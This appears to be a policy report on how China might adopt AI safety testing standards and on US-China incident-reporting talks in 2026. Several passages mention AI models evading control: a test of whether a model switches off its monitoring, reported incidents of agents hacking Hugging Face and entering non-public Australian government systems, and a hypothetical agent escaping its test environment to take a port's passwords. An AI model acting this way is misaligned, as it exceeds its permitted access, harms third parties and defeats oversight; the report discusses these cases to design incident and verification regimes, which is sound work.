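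The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF issued 40 recommendations the following year, and in 2000 it began to name countries it considered uncooperative, which could make foreign banks wary of dealing with them. China became an observer in 2005, brought a new anti-money-laundering law into force in January 2007 and joined that June. Joining meant letting foreign assessors examine its system, but China's banks wanted to expand abroad, and membership gave the country a say in later rules.

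The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 as an agreement among the same seven countries to restrict exports of missiles and their parts. Its strictest controls cover missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China promised to observe the regime's guidelines in the early 1990s, when the United States was offering to lift sanctions, and in 2002 it published an export control list much like the regime's. China applied to join in 2004, but the members, who decide by consensus, did not admit it, amid concerns that Chinese companies were still exporting missile technology.

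| | Common Criteria | FATF | Missile regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What China did | Copied the text | Changed its law and joined | Promised to follow the guidelines and copied much of the list |
| What it cost China | Little, since it kept its own laboratories and certificates | Inspection by foreigners and new duties for its banks | Profitable or politically useful exports |
| What China gained | A ready-made method | Easier access to foreign finance and a say in the rules | Relief from some sanctions, but no seat |

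The outcomes differed more because of what China stood to lose or gain than because of who wrote the rules. China copied a technical method that left it in control at home. It accepted intrusive financial rules when staying outside was expensive and it had the chance to become a member. It also copied the text of the missile rules, but other governments doubted that it would give up the exports, and once they had refused it membership, it had less reason to satisfy them.

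Rules for AI testing records resemble the Common Criteria, so China could probably adopt them without much pressure. A threshold that stopped Chinese companies from releasing their best open-weight models would be more like the missile regime, and China would want something in return, such as market access or a say in where the threshold lies.

### China's use of ISO's AI standards

China already uses ISO and IEC's work in its own AI standards. On 5 October 2025 it published GB/T 46347-2025, a national standard for assessing how well an organisation manages risks from AI. SESEC reported in its April 2026 update that the standard draws on ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. The standard also draws on a Chinese framework for AI safety governance and a national standard identical to ISO's general guidelines on risk.

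The Chinese standard scores an organisation in six areas, from planning and communication to monitoring and review, then assigns it a level from "initial" to "optimization". It adds its own concerns, such as "information cocoons", in which people see only content that matches their existing views. Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard, so an organisation could use much of the same risk process there and in China.

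The standard is voluntary, but CESI has announced pilot assessments in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. SESEC expects Chinese state-linked and large private companies may soon ask their foreign suppliers for such assessments. If so, a universal standard that began as guidance could affect who sells AI in China, much as GB/T 18336 came to affect sales of firewalls.

China adopted the international standard on AI management systems even faster. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, and China published its national version, GB/T 45081, within a year. SESEC's *China’s AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025) lists GB/T 45081 among the committee's published standards and notes that the committee wanted to convert as many international standards as possible to fill gaps in China's own standards.

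This is good evidence that China uses what SC 42 produces, but only indirect evidence for incubation. China belonged to SC 42 while the committee wrote both standards, and neither began as a finished text from a closed allied group. Both standards also let each organisation decide how much risk to accept. China could respond quite differently to a guide from the Network, or to a threshold set by anyone.

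### Would outsiders accept a text they did not shape?

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* warns that countries outside the group, especially China, might resist the group's standards as illegitimate. Submitting the standards to SC 42 would partly address this objection, because China could then propose changes and vote. It would help much less if the allies treated the text as final.

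China developed a security standard for wireless networks called WAPI, tried to make it compulsory at home and later submitted it to JTC 1 through the fast track. In 2006 the members rejected it and approved a rival from IEEE, an engineering body based in the United States. China complained bitterly about the process. Allied governments could also spend years on a text and then lose the vote, although together they have more votes in SC 42 than China has.

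Winning the vote at ISO/IEC might not be enough to get Chinese developers to follow a testing standard. Office Open XML became an international standard over China's objection, but ISO and IEC could not make China use it. Allies that want Chinese developers to follow their standard should therefore give China's comments more weight than they would if they needed only a two-thirds majority.

The allies could invite outside comments early and still control the first draft. NIST accepts comments on its zero drafts from anyone by email, and it says it will consider them before it submits the text. The Network could likewise publish its next guide as a draft, which would probably delay the guide by a few months. Chinese experts could then object before the allies became attached to the wording.

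China is also leading work on 78 international AI standards, according to the Xinhua report *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026). In ISO and IEC, 29 of these cover foundations shared by many uses of AI, such as data governance and safety, and the other 49 concern particular industries. The total includes many standards outside SC 42 and doesn't measure their quality. But if the allies take years to submit their work, SC 42 may already have a Chinese-led project on the same subject, as it does for guidance on the risks of generative AI. The allies would then have to amend that project's draft.

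### What allies might hold back

If allies hand over a method but keep their dangerous test questions secret, other laboratories must write their own, and a poorly funded laboratory may write bad ones. The most experienced institutes would still be better at testing after handing over the standard.

Allies may also want to keep that advantage. NIST (2026) lists tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries among CAISI's main areas of work. The skills a Chinese laboratory needs to test advanced models could also help Chinese developers improve them.

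However, CAISI aims for American dominance in international standards, which gives it a strong reason to share its texts. The United States will probably submit methods and reporting formats readily, but withhold test questions, classified thresholds and the practical skill of its best testers.

### Whether the standard would arrive in time

The Common Criteria became a Chinese national standard almost eight years after the joint project began. Most of that time went on writing the text and getting it through ISO and IEC. China then took only 15 months to adopt it, and later adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in less than a year. On the same timetable as the Common Criteria, testing methods that the Network began to discuss in November 2024 would become Chinese national standards in 2032.

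AI standards are not moving much faster so far. If NIST submitted its documentation draft in early 2027, and SC 42 took as long as it did on its overview of AI testing, the standard would come out in late 2030. The new adoption process might save two years or more, but it would give other countries less influence over the text. Either way, several generations of models would appear in the meantime.

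The delay matters less if the text is public from the start, as the Network's guide was, because developers can follow it without waiting for SC 42. Formal adoption would still be worth having a few years later, since it would strengthen the text's position in trade law and make it easier to incorporate into national standards. But it would come too late to protect anyone from models released in the meantime.

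Someone also has to keep the text up to date after the handover. NIST does not expect to maintain its documentation draft after submitting it, so later changes would depend on SC 42. The Common Criteria countries handled this better by continuing to publish their own free edition and working with ISO and IEC to keep the two editions consistent. The Network could do the same with its guide, revising the advice on prompts and agents whenever the science changed and sending SC 42 only the parts that had stayed the same through several revisions.

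## Admitting China to part of the work

Under incubation, China would see a standard only after the allies had written it. China could take part earlier without becoming a full member of the Network. The members could make it an associate with fewer rights or invite a few Chinese institutions as observers, and the United States could talk to China separately. Scientists and former officials can also meet without speaking for their governments, in what diplomats call a Track II dialogue.

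| Option | What China would see | What it would commit to | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate membership of the Network | Working groups' drafts and some shared resources | Contributing to that work, without a vote | Existing members, or China if it refuses a lesser seat |
| Chinese institutions as observers | Papers from particular projects | Expert advice that doesn't bind the government | Existing members, or Beijing by keeping its experts at home |
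| A US-China channel | Whatever Washington chooses to tell it | Warning the United States of serious incidents | Either government |
| Track II dialogue | Unclassified research and ideas | Nothing | Either government could refuse visas or permission to travel |

### Tiers of membership

Adan and colleagues proposed the tiers in their 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Core members would be countries with an established safety institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. Associates could join working groups and some discussions about decisions but could not vote. Observers would advise on particular projects and could include companies and universities as well as governments.

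Adan and colleagues suggested associate membership for China. If the members would not accept the Chinese government, they could invite institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT as observers. Britain had done something similar at Bletchley, where Chinese officials attended only some meetings.

China has since launched CnAISDA, so it could now argue that it qualifies as a core member. Existing members could reply that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff and did not test models itself. But Kenya and Australia joined the Network before they had named an institute, so applying a strict test only to China would look like an excuse to exclude it.

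China might also reject a seat without a vote, since it wants an equal say in setting AI standards. It accepted observer status in the FATF, which sets standards against money laundering, but became a full member two years later. A non-voting seat would probably be more attractive to China if the members published the conditions for full membership.

Observer status for institutions is easier to try because the plan includes temporary working groups, each with a single task, such as designing one evaluation. If cooperation with a Chinese laboratory went badly, it would end when the project did. But members would have to choose between more useful institutions and ones further from the state. Experts from CAICT, which sits under China's industry ministry, could influence Chinese policy more than a university professor could, but some members would trust them less.

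### Topics that are safe to discuss

Adan and colleagues list four kinds of information that institutes could share at very low risk:

- how a government set up its institute and what it wants to achieve
- which models evaluators should test, and for what
- software for running evaluations
- what counts as an AI incident worth attention

They expect institutes to be more reluctant to share details of a model's architecture or techniques for drawing out its abilities, because a rival could use these to build more powerful systems. They would share methods for national security tests only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence.

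Some of this information is already public. In 2024 the British institute released its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and the Network's July guide gives general advice on drawing out a model's abilities. Discussing either with Chinese experts would reveal little that they could not already read. The members could still keep their newest techniques private.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would go further and have the United States and China share approaches to testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering novel pathogens and deliberately evading human control. Evading control seems the better place to start, because a test of whether a model tries to switch off its monitoring software is of little use to a terrorist, and both governments want to stay in control of their own models. Experts could also discuss the general design of a pathogen test, but sharing its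 tasks would pose an information hazard.

Carnegie recommends Track II talks for the less sensitive subjects. These talks can produce useful wording before governments are ready to negotiate. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, for example, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their statement is not binding, and someone would still have to devise a test for whether a model had crossed that line.

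### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the second round of the dialogue never took place after Trump returned to office.

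Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models from "non-state actors". China presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington did not at first issue a matching statement, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed out.

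On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how this would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

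China accepted at least the basic idea within a week. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The two texts probably cover the same systems, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI in general. Neither text defines an incident.

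| Meeting | What both sides confirmed | What one side proposed or described |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks between the governments on AI | Bessent's protocol on non-state actors |
| New York, 20 September | Further talks | The American notification system |
| Washington, late September | A regular dialogue, another exchange by the end of November and an incident channel | Bessent later added checks before release and human authority over important decisions |
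| Shenzhen, 19 November | No joint text on AI appears to be public | Trump's "minimum guardrails" and Bessent's account of an understanding on military AI |

Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, three days after the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China. Trump said they had agreed it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but added, "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026).

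Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

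It is unclear whether officials held the exchange due in November or counted the leaders' conversation as that exchange. The incident channel, though mainly a promise, is therefore the year's most concrete result.

China's commerce ministry also described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using these consultations helped the AI talks start quickly, because Bessent and He already met regularly, but it also means a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt them.

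### Why a warning system needs standards

In mid-November, with the next exchange due by the end of the month, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents the staff should report or how the other side should respond to a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

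Recent incidents show how hard it would be to draw the line. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The attack was serious, but it is unclear whether it threatened China's national security. A month earlier, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. Australia most needed a warning, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have reached it.

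In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also published by IAPS, Godek and Elmgren propose four tasks for a permanent body: agreeing on definitions and categories of incidents, exchanging information routinely, setting notification procedures, and reviewing incidents afterwards. Technical officials and industry representatives would take part. Industry's participation matters because a developer will often know about an incident before its government does.

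Godek and Elmgren base their plan on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that the two countries can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. But China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Lim and Kok recall that other channels failed in 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

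SC 42's planned data format for incident reports could help both countries describe an incident, but they would still have to decide which incidents require a report.

### One incident, two classifications

Suppose an American company asks a new AI agent to break into a simulated network. On Monday the agent escapes the test environment and enters a Chinese port's computers. It copies some passwords but damages nothing. The port's security team notices on Tuesday, and the American company notices on Thursday.

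The United States and China each rank incidents from 1 to 4 and have promised to report anything at level 3 or above, but the American scale measures harm and the Chinese scale measures the importance of the target.

| | American view | Chinese view |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A test went wrong | Someone in the United States broke into a port |
| Severity | Level 1, because nothing was damaged | Level 4, because a port is critical infrastructure |
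| Duty to report | None | Immediate |
| Evidence | The agent's instructions and full logs | The port's own logs, which show only the break-in |

Washington follows its rules and does not call Beijing. Beijing takes the silence as a sign of guilt and considers breaking into an American port in retaliation, even though each government has kept its promise as it understands it.

A common severity scale could prevent this by counting the access an agent gained as well as the damage it did. The incident might then be at level 3. The two sides would also need to agree on when the time limit for a warning begins. If they allowed 24 hours from when the developer discovered the incident, the American warning would be due on Friday, three days after the port noticed the intruder. China would need to know the rule in advance to avoid reading too much into the delay.

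The warning would be more convincing if it included evidence in an agreed form, such as the model's version, its instructions, and the time and network address of each action. Chinese investigators could compare these with the port's logs. A match would support the American account but would not prove that the break-in was an accident. An intelligence agency could invent a story about a runaway AI agent to cover a deliberate operation, and a company could edit its logs.

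One partial remedy is for developers to give a trusted third party a cryptographic fingerprint of their logs every hour. Any later change to a log would produce a different fingerprint, so a developer could show that it had not altered its logs after China complained, though not that the logs were complete when it made the fingerprint.

### How each side could check the other's claims

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, takes up this problem. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published it on 24 November 2026. The paper draws on lessons from past cooperation and begins by turning general goals into claims that somebody can check. A claim that a developer ran a particular test on a particular model before releasing it is much easier to verify than a promise to test models responsibly, which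 is too vague.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Applied to the claim about the test, they might look like this:

| Approach | A possible check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors read the test records and question staff | They might learn trade secrets, or see only what the company shows them |
| Proof | Cryptography shows that the released model is the one the company tested, without revealing the model | The test itself might be poor |
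| Infrastructure | Devices in a data centre record how the company used its chips | Both countries would have to trust the devices |

Combining inspections with cryptographic proofs would help. For example, an inspector could judge the quality of a test, while a proof could stop the company from releasing a different model under the same name.

How much checking an agreement needs depends on what its members promise. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to halt the development of superintelligence. It would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips to detect cheating. A secret data centre could defeat such an agreement, so inspectors would need to account for nearly all advanced chips. A standard for recording test results could work with far more uncertainty about compliance.

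Auditing is an encouraging precedent for intrusive checks. For years China stopped American regulators from fully inspecting the Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. Under a 2020 US law, those companies faced removal from American exchanges, and in August 2022 China agreed to inspections. That December the American regulator said it had obtained complete access for the first time. But China had a strong financial reason to agree, and the inspectors examined accounts, which are less sensitive than the weights of a frontier model.

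Shih and colleagues caution that some of their methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both governments accept will take more research and testing, with help from officials and companies. They also want research on verification that both countries can trust, because neither is likely to rely on a device the other designed alone.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. The two papers are not fully independent, since Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann co-wrote both.

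### The objections to including China

The first worry is that sensitive information would leak to China. Limiting the agenda to safe topics would prevent most leaks, but people reveal more in conversation than in documents. An experienced Chinese evaluator could learn a good deal about what American laboratories find difficult from the questions their staff ask. Relying on published drafts and written comments would reduce this risk, but would sacrifice the informal conversation that makes meetings useful.

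Critics also doubt that China would act in good faith. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Even if it is true, the United States could benefit from a warning about a dangerous incident. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States has an interest in cooperation even if it does not trust China, share its frontier models or slow its own development. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains.

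This reply works well for warnings but much less well for limits on dangerous models. Ignoring a warning mostly harms the country that ignores it, whereas a country that secretly breaks a limit could gain an advantage over one that keeps it. Limits would therefore need the kind of verification that Shih and colleagues describe, while an incident channel could start without it.

Including China could also slow the work down. The Network took 20 months to produce its first guide with ten friendly members. As an associate without a vote, China could not block a text, but the members would have to keep deciding which papers it could see. Limiting its involvement to a single project with a deadline would reduce the delay. Kristina Fort's alternative, in which one American and one Chinese institute negotiate alone, would not affect the Network's schedule.

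The loss of candour among allies is harder to avoid. A British evaluator might hesitate to admit in front of Chinese officials that a test had failed or that an American company's safeguards were weak. The Network could hold closed sessions, as Britain did at Bletchley, but if the members moved every serious discussion into them, China would soon notice that its seat was worth little.

Recent talks between the two countries give little reason to expect quick results. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published just before Xi's visit to Washington, says they had produced little but frustration. It still recommends building channels now, so they are in place when the dangers become harder to ignore. Definitions of incidents are a sensible first subject, because IAPS considers them safe to share and the channel both governments have promised cannot work without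 them.
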